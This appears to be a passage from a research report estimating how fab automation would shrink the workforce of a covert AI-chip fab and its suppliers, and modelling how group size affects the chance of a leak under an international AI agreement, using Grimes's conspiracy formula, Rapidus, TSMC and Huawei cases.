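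Rapidus has nevertheless hired steadily. It was adding 20 to 30 people a month in early 2024 (Government of Japan, 2024). By December 2025 it had more than 1,000 regular employees, and about 950 people, including agency staff, worked for it in Hokkaido, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). It does not plan to begin mass production until the second half of fiscal 2027, which starts in October 2027.

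Rapidus's fab will start at about 6,000 wafers a month, close to the size of the model fab. A staff of 950 would be 158 people per 1,000 wafers, compared with 130 for the model fab. Rapidus also packages chips on the site and plans to develop a 1.4-nanometre process, which probably explains some of the difference. The company has to install and calibrate more than 200 tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*, which is close to the model fab's 250. Rapidus's staffing is therefore no evidence that a highly automated fab of this size can start up with far fewer people than the estimated 650.

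Rapidus may need fewer employees per wafer once it grows. It plans to reach 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting production. If it did so with fewer than 1,250 employees, it would have fewer per wafer than TSMC's planned Dresden fab, even though its chips need many more manufacturing steps. That would be good evidence that automation saves labour at scale, but little evidence about the fixed crew a small fab needs.

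### More output per worker, more workers

Automation can reduce the staff of each fab while the industry employs more people. Industry employment equals output divided by output per employee, so if output doubles and output per employee rises by 50%, employment rises by a third (2/1.5 ≈ 1.33).

SK hynix intends to expand capacity and improve its existing fabs at the same time because "new fabs take a long time to build and to ramp up," Doh said, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *SK hynix approves $38B+ investment in two new memory fabs* (2026) reports that the company's board approved the two fabs in August, at a cost of about $38 billion. Doh also said high-bandwidth memory and customised chips had made fabs too complex to run on human experience and fixed rules alone. Some of the new automation will therefore go towards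 handling that complexity rather than cutting staff.

TSMC shows the same pattern. Its workforce grew in 2025, but its shipments grew faster, so output per employee rose by about 7%. Ten years at that rate would double output per employee, and the same gain would cut the model fab's headcount from 650 to about 320. One year is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast, especially since TSMC was filling idle capacity.

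Labour forecasts assume that the industry will keep hiring. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, forecast that the US chip industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and that 67,000 of them could go unfilled. The total includes chip designers as well as fab staff, and the forecast predates the current automation plans. A plan from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat aims to train 424 people for Hokkaido's chip industry in fiscal 2026, 670 in 2030 and 976 in 2035. The plan centres on Rapidus, so the government does not seem to expect the company's automated fab to reduce the region's need for skilled workers. These targets may overstate the fab's own hiring, because governments like to promise jobs and some of the trainees will work for suppliers.

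A shortage of workers also gives chipmakers a reason to automate faster. If they can't fill 67,000 jobs, they will pay for robots that would otherwise cost too much, and a state could later use those robots in a covert fab.

### Software is ahead of repair

AI has improved fastest at work done entirely on a computer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Much of the work in a fab office is done on a computer, including scheduling, searching lot histories and writing control software. Bahadur and da Silva of SEMI report, without naming the fabs, that AI agents have achieved double-digit percentage improvements in throughput and cycle time by changing routes, batch sizes and schedules.

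Routine maintenance is harder to automate because a robot has to reach into a machine. Parts sit in different places on different tools, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Samsung must standardise its maintenance procedures before robots can carry them out. But the model fab needs about 400 wet cleans a month, so engineers have many chances to improve the robot.

Unexpected repairs offer far fewer examples. Suppose each of the model fab's 50 types of tool can fail in 40 ways that need different repairs, and each of its 250 tools fails four times a year. The fab would make 1,000 repairs a year from a list of 2,000, so the average repair would come up once every two years. A tool maker with thousands of machines could gather more examples, and SEMI's workshop summary describes training robots in simulations before they reach the fab. Robots trained this way might manage most repairs by the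 mid-2030s. They would still meet failures that nobody had simulated, and the broken tool might be the fab's only one of its type.

Experts disagree about how close the industry is to a lights-out factory. The same summary describes it as becoming "a concrete, engineering roadmap". Da Silva had earlier called a factory operating in the dark unrealistic, and his article with Bahadur describes fabs that learn and optimise themselves, which could still need staff. An unnamed industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs suit robots well because their routes and equipment are fixed, but that the long-term question is how much of the on-site engineers' work robots can take over.

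### Three crews for the model fab

The table compares today's crew with two possible crews for the mid-2030s. The high-automation crew is for a fab using methods that companies already sell or have tested, assuming these work about as well as their makers claim. The near-unmanned crew is for a fab where robots can do nearly all routine work and many repairs, and AI can do most of the engineers' analysis. All the numbers are estimates made for this report.

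| Group | Today | High automation | Near-unmanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Maintenance technicians | 125 | 75 | 25 |
| Engineers on shift | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Shift managers and control room | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Automation staff on shift | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Technicians for power, water, gases and chemicals | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Equipment engineers | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Process, yield and integration engineers | 150 | 115 | 35 |
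| Automation and software staff, by day | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Planning, industrial engineering and purchasing | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Facilities engineers, quality, safety and training | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Managers and administrators | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| **Total** | **650** | **450** | **180** |
| **Range** | **450–1,000** | **310–690** | **125–275** |

The ranges for the two future crews apply the same percentage cuts to the low and high estimates for today.

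High automation removes eight of the ten operator posts, or 40 people. Mobile robots and unpacking machines already do some of this work, and the two remaining posts cover stuck vehicles and odd deliveries. High automation also removes ten of the 25 maintenance posts, or 50 people. Robots that halved the labour of wet cleans and prevented every failed one would account for about 40 of those 50, and the rest would have to come from fewer breakdowns. Four of the eight engineering posts on shift go because software like the system that Hu and colleagues tested can sort out alarms much faster. Intel's reported saving of 15 to 20% for utility technicians would remove one post in six.

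The estimate for the daytime engineers relies on SK hynix's claim that some of their jobs now take half as long. If those jobs fill half of an engineer's week, the fab needs a quarter fewer engineers, which cuts about 60 of the 250 equipment, process, yield and integration engineers. The figure of 30 jobs saved in planning, support and management is a guess. But the fab also needs about ten more people to look after the software and robots.

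The only figure from a working factory for the near-unmanned crew is Samsung's 85% cut on its packaging lines. The same cut would reduce the model fab's 175 operators and maintenance technicians to 26, about the same as the 25 in the table. But it would probably be harder to achieve in a fab, because packaging relies far less on vacuum chambers that technicians have to open. No fab has come close to the other large reduction, from 250 daytime engineers to 60.

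### Running an old process or starting a new one

Rapidus also needed many engineers to start its 2-nanometre process, even though it licensed the process from IBM. It sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and about 80 of them later returned to Chitose to transfer the process and tune it for production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). Many were veterans. In Takenaka's interview *Integrating Semiconductor Research and Production* (2023), Rapidus's president said that new employees were about fifty on average, because the company needed people who could go straight to Albany and master the technology. Rapidus has not yet published a yield for the process.

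Today's crew has 150 process, yield and integration engineers, and the high-automation crew has 115. Either crew could probably start a process that another fab had already developed, though the smaller one would have less time for problems that software couldn't explain. Both would struggle to invent an advanced process, which might take another 200 engineers.

The near-unmanned crew has only 35 such engineers, fewer than half the number that Rapidus sent back to Chitose. It could run a mature process, but it would need outside experts when something unfamiliar went wrong. A state could start the fab with a larger crew and reduce it later. The engineers who left would still know what the fab made, so the number of people who could reveal the secret would depend on the size of the original crew.

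With faster progress in AI, a system might be able to plan experiments and interpret failures as well as Rapidus's veterans by the mid-2030s, in which case 35 engineers might be enough to start a process. Rapidus's design could also help, because processing wafers singly lets engineers try a different setting on each one. According to Futurum, the company hopes to reach a commercial yield in three to six months instead of the usual year. If that works, a fab starting 280 wafers a month could run far more experiments than if it tried one setting on each of its 11 lots.

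On present evidence, a model fab that needs 650 people today would most likely need between 320 and 450 in the mid-2030s. The lower figure assumes that TSMC's recent gains continue for a decade. A crew of 180 is possible, but it would require a mature process and robots that nobody has yet demonstrated in a working fab.

Shrinking the fab would not cut many more jobs. At 280 wafers a month, the near-unmanned crew could lose three maintenance posts, one engineering post and one utilities post, which together take 25 people to fill, and perhaps 20 of its daytime staff. That would leave about 135 people, a little under half of the 285 that a fab of that size would need today.

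## Which workers outside the running fab does automation leave in place?

The crews estimated so far, from 650 people today down to perhaps 135, all work in a fab that already exists. Other people have to build the fab, install its tools and get its process working. Once it runs, it depends on the staff of many other companies. Automation does little to shrink most of these groups.

### Builders

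Some of the best published figures on fab construction workers come from TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. ENR's *Taiwan Semiconductor Plans to Build Second Fab at Phoenix Site* reports that TSMC expected more than 10,000 construction workers to build the first two fabs. When TSMC began installing advanced equipment in the first one, 12,000 people were on the site every day, according to Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction*. The newer south campus has 12,000 to 15,000 builders, according to a White House figure in Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. TSMC employs just over 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026).

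A daily count understates how many people see a site, because different trades work there at different stages of construction. The US government expects the expansion to employ another 40,000 different construction and trade workers over four years, about three for every worker on the south campus now. That forecast may be too high, since governments like to announce jobs.

ENR reports that the first two fabs would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. With 12,000 builders, that is 240 builders for every 1,000 wafers a month. At that ratio, the model fab would need 1,200 builders at the peak, and about 3,600 different people over the project if turnover matched Arizona's. The real numbers would probably be higher, because a small fab still needs its own power, water and gas systems. If the crew averaged half its peak size over three years, the job would take 1,800 person-years,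 so a crew of 300 would need six years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends watching for the construction of new fabs, and a slower project gives inspectors more time to notice it.

A large workforce does not rule out secrecy. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers, and the FBI checked each one's background, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*.

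Most builders could report only where the site is and that it contains a clean room. They would not know what the fab was going to make, and they could tell whether the government had declared it only if the agreement published a list of declared sites. The designers and lead contractors would know much more, because they plan the power, gas and exhaust connections for each tool. They therefore have a list of the tools, which is a clue to the chip generation, long before the first operator arrives. Fab automation does not reduce this work, and it adds a little because workers must install the ceiling tracks.

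### Installers and the engineers who start the line

Field service engineers install the tools. If each of the model fab's 250 tools takes four people eight weeks to install, the work comes to 8,000 person-weeks, enough to occupy about 175 people for a year. The smallest fab considered earlier, with one tool of each of 50 types, would need a fifth of the labour but more than a fifth of the people, because an engineer who can install an etcher usually can't install a scanner. With two specialists for each type, 100 people would go inside the building. Remote guidance would reduce only the visits from abroad.

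A new line also needs people who have run the process before. TSMC said it had to send more than 1,000 skilled workers from Taiwan to finish its first Arizona fab on time and within budget, according to Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies*. About half of the site's 2,200 employees then came from Taiwan. The site had 3,000 employees by May 2025, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025), and TrendForce cites a report that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings. TSMC was still trying to bring people in after the fab had reached mass production, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) describes its trouble getting visas for them.

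TSMC was building in a country with few experienced fab workers, so 1,000 is probably too high an estimate for a small fab at home. The roughly 80 engineers Rapidus brought back from Albany to tune its process are a better guide. Engineers like these would know what a covert fab made, and their former colleagues would probably notice if 80 of them left at about the same time.

Huawei's new chipmaking complex in Shenzhen is partly comparable to a secret fab. The company discloses little about it, but it is not secret in the sense used here because no agreement requires China to declare it. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes aggressive recruitment by Huawei that has caused unease in the rest of the Chinese chip industry. The article also finds it much harder to estimate when Huawei's fabs will reach volume production than when SMIC's will, so outsiders learned about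 the hiring before they could judge the output.

Copying recipes and trained models from a declared fab could shrink the start-up team somewhat, but engineers would still have to fix the new line's unfamiliar faults.

### Toolmakers, mask shops and materials firms

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, counts more than 1,000 steps in the supply chain for advanced chips, spread over many countries. Few of a supplier's employees deal with any one customer, so total headcounts overstate how many people could report a covert fab. If ten people handled the orders, final tests, shipping and spare parts for each of 50 types of tool, about 500 people at the toolmakers would have some contact with the fab. They would know which tool was ordered and where it was delivered, but not what the fab made.

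A small fab might need only one lithography scanner. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute write that a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. Without extreme-ultraviolet scanners, fabs must repeat the dozen or so most critical steps two to four times on older immersion scanners, which print through a layer of water. That makes at most about 116 passes per wafer. A fab making 280 wafers a month would need some 390,000 passes a year, and Fedasiuk and Torres put one scanner's theoretical limit at 2.4 million, so a single scanner would be enough. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and they estimate that close to 90 went to China. One more would not stand out, so inspectors would need to know where each one ended up. The machines also need specialised maintenance about every six months.

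Mask makers see much more of the product because they work from the chip's layout, in which an expert could recognise the repeated blocks that multiply matrices. But a fab that makes one product needs only one set of masks and occasional replacements, so the work involves few people. Mask makers also might not know which fab would use the masks.

Workers at suppliers of wafers, photoresist and gases know the least about the fab. A fab that uses 280 wafers a month needs 3,360 a year, or about 135 boxes of 25. TSMC alone shipped 15 million in 2025, so nobody at a wafer maker would notice an order that small. A driver who delivers gas would know the address, though, and might wonder why a building with no company name needed so much nitrogen.

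Fab automation removes none of these jobs. If the fab buys robots and transport systems, it adds suppliers. A bigger threat to detection is that more suppliers may be in the same country as the fab. Just as many people would know about the orders, but fewer would live where a foreign intelligence service could easily approach them. American Affairs predicts that by 2028 new Chinese fabs will be able to run with half of their tools made in China. It also reports that China's chip industry association told its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry.

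Even a closely guarded supplier can attract attention. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’* summarises a Reuters report that former ASML engineers completed a prototype lithography machine in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. However, American Affairs cites a December 2025 Reuters report, apparently the same one, as an example of unreliable coverage, so the case is weak evidence that such a project would leak.

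A rule from nuclear inspection could make suppliers' employees more useful for detecting secret fabs. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules that many states have accepted, governments must declare their nuclear plants and the factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that discovering an undeclared factory of this kind would strongly suggest other undeclared nuclear activities, since the state would have little peaceful reason to hide it. If an AI agreement required states to declare their mask shops and toolmakers, an employee of an undeclared mask shop could provide evidence of a covert fab without knowing where it was.

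### Memory and packaging

An AI processor is unfinished when it leaves the fab. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the H100 as one processor die beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or five in some versions. A covert programme making 100,000 H100-class processors a year would need up to 600,000 memory stacks.

Making those stacks takes more wafers than making the processors. Suppose each stack contains eight memory dies of 110 square millimetres, and half of all dies end up in a working stack. The earlier formula gives about 580 dies per wafer, so the programme would need about 16,500 memory wafers a year, or 1,400 a month. That is five times the 280 a month it needs for processors, not counting the base die under each stack. A memory fab of that size would need about 370 people, if we interpolate between the earlier estimates of 285 people for 280 wafers a month and 650 for 5,000.

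A state could instead take the stacks from an existing manufacturer, but *The Closing Window* (2026) includes high-bandwidth memory among the inputs that only a handful of suppliers make. American Affairs names CXMT as the only company in mainland China with well-documented prospects of making meaningful quantities, mostly of older generations. Sales and planning staff at a memory maker could see 600,000 stacks going to a buyer that had declared no processors, though they might not know where the processors came from.

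The packaging plant mounts the processor and memory side by side. Its engineers could recognize the product as an AI chip more easily than almost anyone in the fab, because they would see a very large die surrounded by memory stacks. At 100,000 chips a year, the plant would finish only about 11 an hour. Perhaps 40 operators and technicians and 50 engineers and support staff could handle that volume.

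Automation also reduces packaging staff more than any other group. If the plant matched the 85% cut in production staff that Clubic reported for Samsung's converted lines, it would go from 40 operators and technicians to six. The engineers who recognise the product would remain. Memory fabs use much the same transport and control systems as logic fabs, so automation should reduce their staff by similar proportions.

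### A new fab or a hidden line

A state could make undeclared chips in a new fab or on a hidden line, meaning undeclared production inside a declared plant. The table compares how many additional people each would need to make 100,000 processors a year. It assumes that the plant with the hidden line already makes similar chips and has declared memory and packaging suppliers. All the numbers are rough estimates, and the figure for builders assumes that construction crews for smaller fabs shrink in the same proportion as the fabs' staff.

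| Group | New covert fab | Hidden line in a declared plant |
|---|---|---|
| Builders at the peak | 500 | 0 |
| Tool installers | 100 | 0 |
| Engineers sent to start the process | 80 | 0 |
| Fab staff | 285 | 6 |
| Toolmakers' staff who handle the orders | 500 | 0 |
| Memory fab staff | 370 | a few |
| Packaging staff | 90 | a few |
| **Total** | **about 1,900** | **10 to 20** |

High automation would cut the staff of the new covert fab and its memory fab by about 30%, as it did for the model fab, and would remove 34 packaging jobs. Together, these cuts would remove about 240 of the 1,900 people. Most of the people outside the fab's own staff who might reveal it would still be needed.

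A hidden line needs so few extra people because the plant already has a building, tools, a working process and a fixed crew. At the earlier ratio of 23 people per 1,000 wafers a month, 280 extra wafers a month would require six more fab staff. Those wafers would add less than 1% to the output of a typical advanced-logic fab, which starts 32,000 a month. Builders and installers would have done nothing unusual, and mask makers would not see a new layout if the hidden chips had the same design as declared ones. Most of the plant's staff would handle the extra lots without knowing that anything was wrong. Only the planners who released the lots, the automation staff who could alter the records and whoever took the finished wafers away would have to know.

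Scher and Thiergart think covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that regulations with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. That is plausible for a new fab with its own suppliers, but it does not apply to a hidden line, which uses the declared supply chain. For declared fabs they propose inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves most interviews to domestic authorities, with international inspectors doing spot checks. This could work against a company cheating its own government, but not if the government ran the line.

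Wasil and colleagues suggest that on-site inspections could compare a plant's real capacity with the declared figure, though they warn that inspections are intrusive and could expose trade secrets. A capacity check could miss a difference of 1%, because output varies by more than that when tools break down. Inspectors would also have to account for test wafers and scrap, which a large fab produces constantly.

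The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism about declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that in about 50 years no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection regime. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which those inspections missed. Those states may have avoided declared plants because inspectors measured the material there carefully. An AI agreement without equally careful counts of wafers and chips would not deter a hidden line in a declared fab in the same way.

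Inspectors could also count memory stacks. Making 100,000 hidden processors would take up to 600,000 stacks, which would be missing from another company's accounts even if the plant's own wafer records looked right. To hide this, the state would also need people at the memory maker to falsify records. A line of undeclared tools in a closed-off part of the plant would be easier to discover, because installers would have to bring the tools in and hundreds of employees would walk past a door they couldn't open.

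## How does the chance of a leak depend on how many people know?

Only 10 to 20 people might need to know about a hidden line in a declared plant, while a new covert fab and its suppliers might involve about 1,900. The larger group is more likely to leak, but the chance of a leak doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people. A simple formula shows why cutting a fab's staff sometimes greatly reduces the chance of detection and sometimes barely changes it.

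### Many small risks

Suppose that everyone who knows about a fab has the same small chance p of revealing it in any one year, whatever the others do. If p is 0.001, about one person in a thousand talks each year. The chance that a given person stays silent for T years is e^(−pT). For N people to stay silent, each of them must, so their chances multiply to e^(−pNT). The chance L of at least one leak is the remainder:

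L = 1 − e^(−pNT)

The product pNT is the expected number of leaks. With 1,000 people, a rate of 0.001 and five years, it is 5. The chance of no leak is then e^(−5), or 0.7%, so L is 99%. The table gives the chance of a leak within five years for three group sizes and two rates. The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often fab workers reveal secrets.

| People who know | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
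|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 300 | 78% | 14% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |

At the lower rate, cutting the group by 70%, from 1,000 people to 300, reduces the chance of a leak by nearly two thirds, from 39% to 14%. At the higher rate, the chance falls by only about a fifth, because the expected number of leaks drops from about five to one or two, so at least one leak is still likely. If p were 0.01, the expected number would fall from 50 to 15, and a leak would be practically certain with either group.

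A smaller group also takes longer to leak. The average wait for the first leak is 1/(pN) years. At the higher rate, that is one year for 1,000 people and more than three years for 300, and a covert fab would be making chips throughout.

In the formula, headcount and willingness to talk (p) are interchangeable. A hundred people at a rate of 0.001 are as likely to leak as 1,000 people at 0.0001, which is why 39% appears twice in the table. Any estimate of how automation affects detection therefore depends on p, and estimates of p are poor.

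### Grimes's estimate from three exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to measure p is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to know whether thousands of people could have kept quiet about a faked Moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer. For three real secrets that insiders had exposed, he estimated how many people were involved and how long each secret lasted.

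The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence.

Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. Setting L to 0.5 in the simple formula gives p = 0.693/(NT). For PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, p is about 0.0000039. Grimes's own formula differs slightly and gives 0.0000041.

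| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Grimes's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest. For the model fab's 650 employees over five years, the lowest rate gives a 1.3% chance of a leak and the highest gives 55%.

Grimes used the lowest rate, to be generous to the conspirators, and still concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". But he counted a secret as untenable once its chance of exposure passed 5%. At his lowest rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have only a 4% chance of exposure in ten years. That may be enough to worry a conspirator, but it is too low for an intelligence service to rely on getting a tip.

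His formula also gives odd results for large groups. He calculates the chance that at least one person leaks within a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and then treats it as the yearly rate of leaks. A probability can't exceed 1, so his rate never rises above one leak a year, however many people know. If a million people each had a 1% chance of talking in a year, his formula would put the chance of exposure in the first year at 63%, while the simple formula would put it at almost 100%. The two formulas nearly agree for groups as unlikely to leak as his three examples.

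*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a more serious error about five weeks after publication. Grimes had multiplied the current rate of leaks by the total time elapsed, which is right only if the number of people never changes. When he let the conspirators die off, the total chance of exposure eventually fell, which is impossible because a leak can't be undone. The corrected formula adds up the rate over time, so the chance can only rise. His estimates of p did not change, because they assumed a constant number of people. But for a one-off event whose participants were 40 on average, the number of people who could take part before the chance of exposure passed 5% rose from about 650 to 1,328, with the new figure counted over ten years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* applies the corrected formula to more recent claims.

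The correction matters for a fab because people join and leave. It replaces NT in the simple formula with the total person-years for which people know the secret, including the years after they leave. Suppose the model fab keeps 650 employees but replaces 10% of them each year. After five years, it has 325 former employees who still know the secret. Current and former staff account for about 4,060 person-years, compared with 3,250 if nobody had left. At a rate of 0.0001 per person-year, turnover raises the chance of a leak from 28% to 33%.

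### Why the true rate could be higher or lower

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's three cases can't support any general conclusion about how long secrets last, because Grimes could only study secrets that came out and nobody knows how many did not. Leaving out the secrets that held would make the estimates of p too high. If nine other programmes as large as PRISM had each stayed secret for six years, there would have been one leak in ten times as many person-years, and the estimate would fall to about a tenth.

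Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions rather than the people who could have exposed the secret, which would instead make the estimated leak rate too low. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, though he acknowledges that far fewer people probably knew of the programme. If 1,000 did, his formula gives a rate of 0.00012, which is 30 times as high.

In the FBI case, the estimated rate depends heavily on who counts as knowing and when the secret began. Grimes counted 500 forensic staff and dated the secret from 1992, when a scientist at the laboratory began writing to his superiors about the problems. Counting only the 28 analysts who specialised in hair evidence would raise p to about 0.004, while dating the secret from the laboratory's opening in 1932 would lower it to 0.00002, a 200-fold difference. A reader commenting on the paper in PLOS ONE's *Reader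 Comments* (2016) called its input values "completely unsupportable". That is harsh, since Grimes explained his choices and called the results conservative approximations, but his estimates are too uncertain to predict when a particular fab would leak.

The cases also differ from each other and from a covert fab. Hagen notes that the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so the evidence was available to anyone who looked. Snowden took extraordinary risks to copy and release documents, so his case is weak evidence of what a typical employee would do.

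Grimes assumed that any leak ends a secret, but people have ignored many leaks. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, alleged that it was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden did. Hagen argues that Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he had proof. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment in 1972 after several failed attempts. A group of Black professionals that included a health service employee sent an editorial about the experiment to two leading newspapers, and nothing happened.

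The formula can allow for this by changing the exponent to qpNT, where q is the share of leaks that lead to action. With 1,000 people and a rate of 0.001 leaks per person per year, there would be five leaks on average over five years. If only one in five led to action, the chance of exposure would fall from 99% to 63%. For 300 people, it would fall from 78% to 26%. An AI agreement could raise q, because inspectors could check a tip that a newspaper could not prove. But q would still be low if they received many false tips or the accused state refused them entry.

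### When people are not alike

People also differ in how likely they are to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, an article on when such theories deserve belief, cites the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it. The article argues that Snowden lost a lot by exposing the surveillance but saw a greater reward in doing so. An engineer at a covert fab who talked could face prison or harm to relatives, but might do it for money, for asylum or out of a belief that the chips were dangerous.

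The formula still works when individuals have different rates, because pN can be replaced with the sum of those rates. A greater difficulty is that some influences raise or lower everyone's rate together. Suppose a service thinks p is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.0001 for the whole workforce. The chance of a leak in five years is then the average of the two columns in the first table: 69% for 1,000 people, 46% for 300 and 22% for 100. Using the average rate of 0.00055 instead would give 94%, 56% and 24%. A leak from a large workforce is therefore less certain than the average rate implies, because if some workers are frightened or loyal, most of their colleagues probably are too.

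*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that whistleblowers would be likely, because states would only sign such an agreement if concern about AI were widespread. This is more convincing for countries where people can discuss the danger openly. Even there, the staff of a covert fab would not be typical citizens, since the government could choose them and tell them that the fab was vital to national security. Scher and Thiergart are also optimistic about whistleblower programmes, but they don't estimate how often people would come forward.

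Cutting staff could itself change each person's rate of leaking. Grimes suggested that if a conspiracy removes some of its members, the remaining ones might panic or fall out. In his example, the number of conspirators halves every five years while each remaining member's rate doubles. In the simple formula, pN then stays the same, so the smaller group is as likely to leak as the original one. Automating jobs is much less drastic than removing conspirators, but employees who lost their jobs might still become more willing to talk.

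### Adding builders and suppliers

People outside the fab can also reveal it. If each group has its own size and its own rate, the expected leaks add up:

L = 1 − e^(−T × (p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + …))

Suppose 1,000 people work in the fab, each with a leak rate of 0.001 per year, and 5,000 builders, installers and suppliers' employees each have a rate of 0.0001. The outsiders know less and have less reason to think anything is wrong, but together they contribute half as many expected leaks as the fab's staff. Over five years, the chance of a leak is 99.9%. Reducing the fab's staff to 300 lowers it only to 98%. Even if nobody worked in the fab, there would be a 92% chance that the outsiders would reveal it.

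If the outsiders know nothing worth reporting, the chance of a leak with 300 fab staff falls to 78%. Most real cases lie between these two cases, since many outsiders know only an address or an order. If one in ten outsiders knew something worth reporting, the chance with 300 fab staff would be about 83%. The chance of a leak therefore depends more on the fab's own headcount when its suppliers know little.

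### What automation does to the model fab's chances

The table applies the formula to the three crews estimated for the model fab, over five years. The columns with outsiders add 5,000 people whose rate is a tenth of the crew's.

| Crew | Crew only, p = 0.001 | With outsiders | Crew only, p = 0.0001 | With outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 650 people | 96% | 99.7% | 28% | 44% |
| High automation, 450 | 89% | 99% | 20% | 38% |
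| Near-unmanned, 180 | 59% | 97% | 9% | 29% |

High automation makes little difference to the chance of a leak in the columns where p is 0.001. A near-unmanned crew makes more difference, but only if outsiders reveal little. At the lower rates, the chance of a leak is below 50% even with today's crew, so an intelligence service could not rely on volunteers at any level of automation. Grimes's highest rate falls between these extremes and gives a chance of 55% for today's crew, 42% for the highly automated crew and 20% for the near-unmanned crew, not counting outsiders.

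At the higher rate, the near-unmanned crew would have a 50% chance of leaking within 3.9 years, compared with 1.1 years for today's crew. In the extra 2.8 years, the model fab could make about 5 million more processors at full output. That is an upper limit, because a new fab takes time to reach full output and a good yield.

These figures count every leak equally, including one from an operator who knows only that the building contains a clean room. Leaks that identify the product are rarer. At the higher rate, the chance of such a leak within five years would be 53% for the 150 process, yield and integration engineers in today's crew and 16% for the 35 engineers in the near-unmanned crew. The chance of a leak that reveals what the fab makes therefore falls by more than two thirds, while the chance of one that reveals the fab exists falls by less than half. Engineers who started up the fab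 and then left would raise both chances.

Shrinking a fab to 280 wafers a month also lowers the chance of a leak. At the higher leak rate, a fab that size with today's 285 employees would have a 76% chance of a leak within five years, and one with a near-unmanned crew of about 135 would have a 49% chance. If only the 10 to 20 people who know about a hidden line could leak it, the chance is 5 to 10%. With so few people in the know, inspectors would have to rely mainly on counting wafers and memory stacks.

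### Huawei's fabs

Two recent Chinese projects allow a rough check on the formula, because in both cases the people in charge tried to hide something important.

The Chinese electronics company Huawei began making chips in 2022. American rules restricted sales to it, so it had reason to hide its involvement in a fab. In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association told its members in a presentation that Huawei had bought at least two existing plants and was building at least three more, according to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023). Bloomberg saw the presentation and reported on it. *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* adds that the association claimed Huawei had bought the plants through affiliates, which could import restricted equipment as long as Huawei's role stayed secret. Neither article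 explains how the association got its information.

The disclosure came less than two years after Huawei entered the business. It covered who owned the plants and roughly how many there were, but not which chips each would make. SemiAnalysis added detail in October 2024, including a partial chart of how the companies were related and satellite images of unrestricted fabs beside restricted ones. It estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The toolmakers' staff must have known a lot about those orders, but not necessarily who controlled the buyers.

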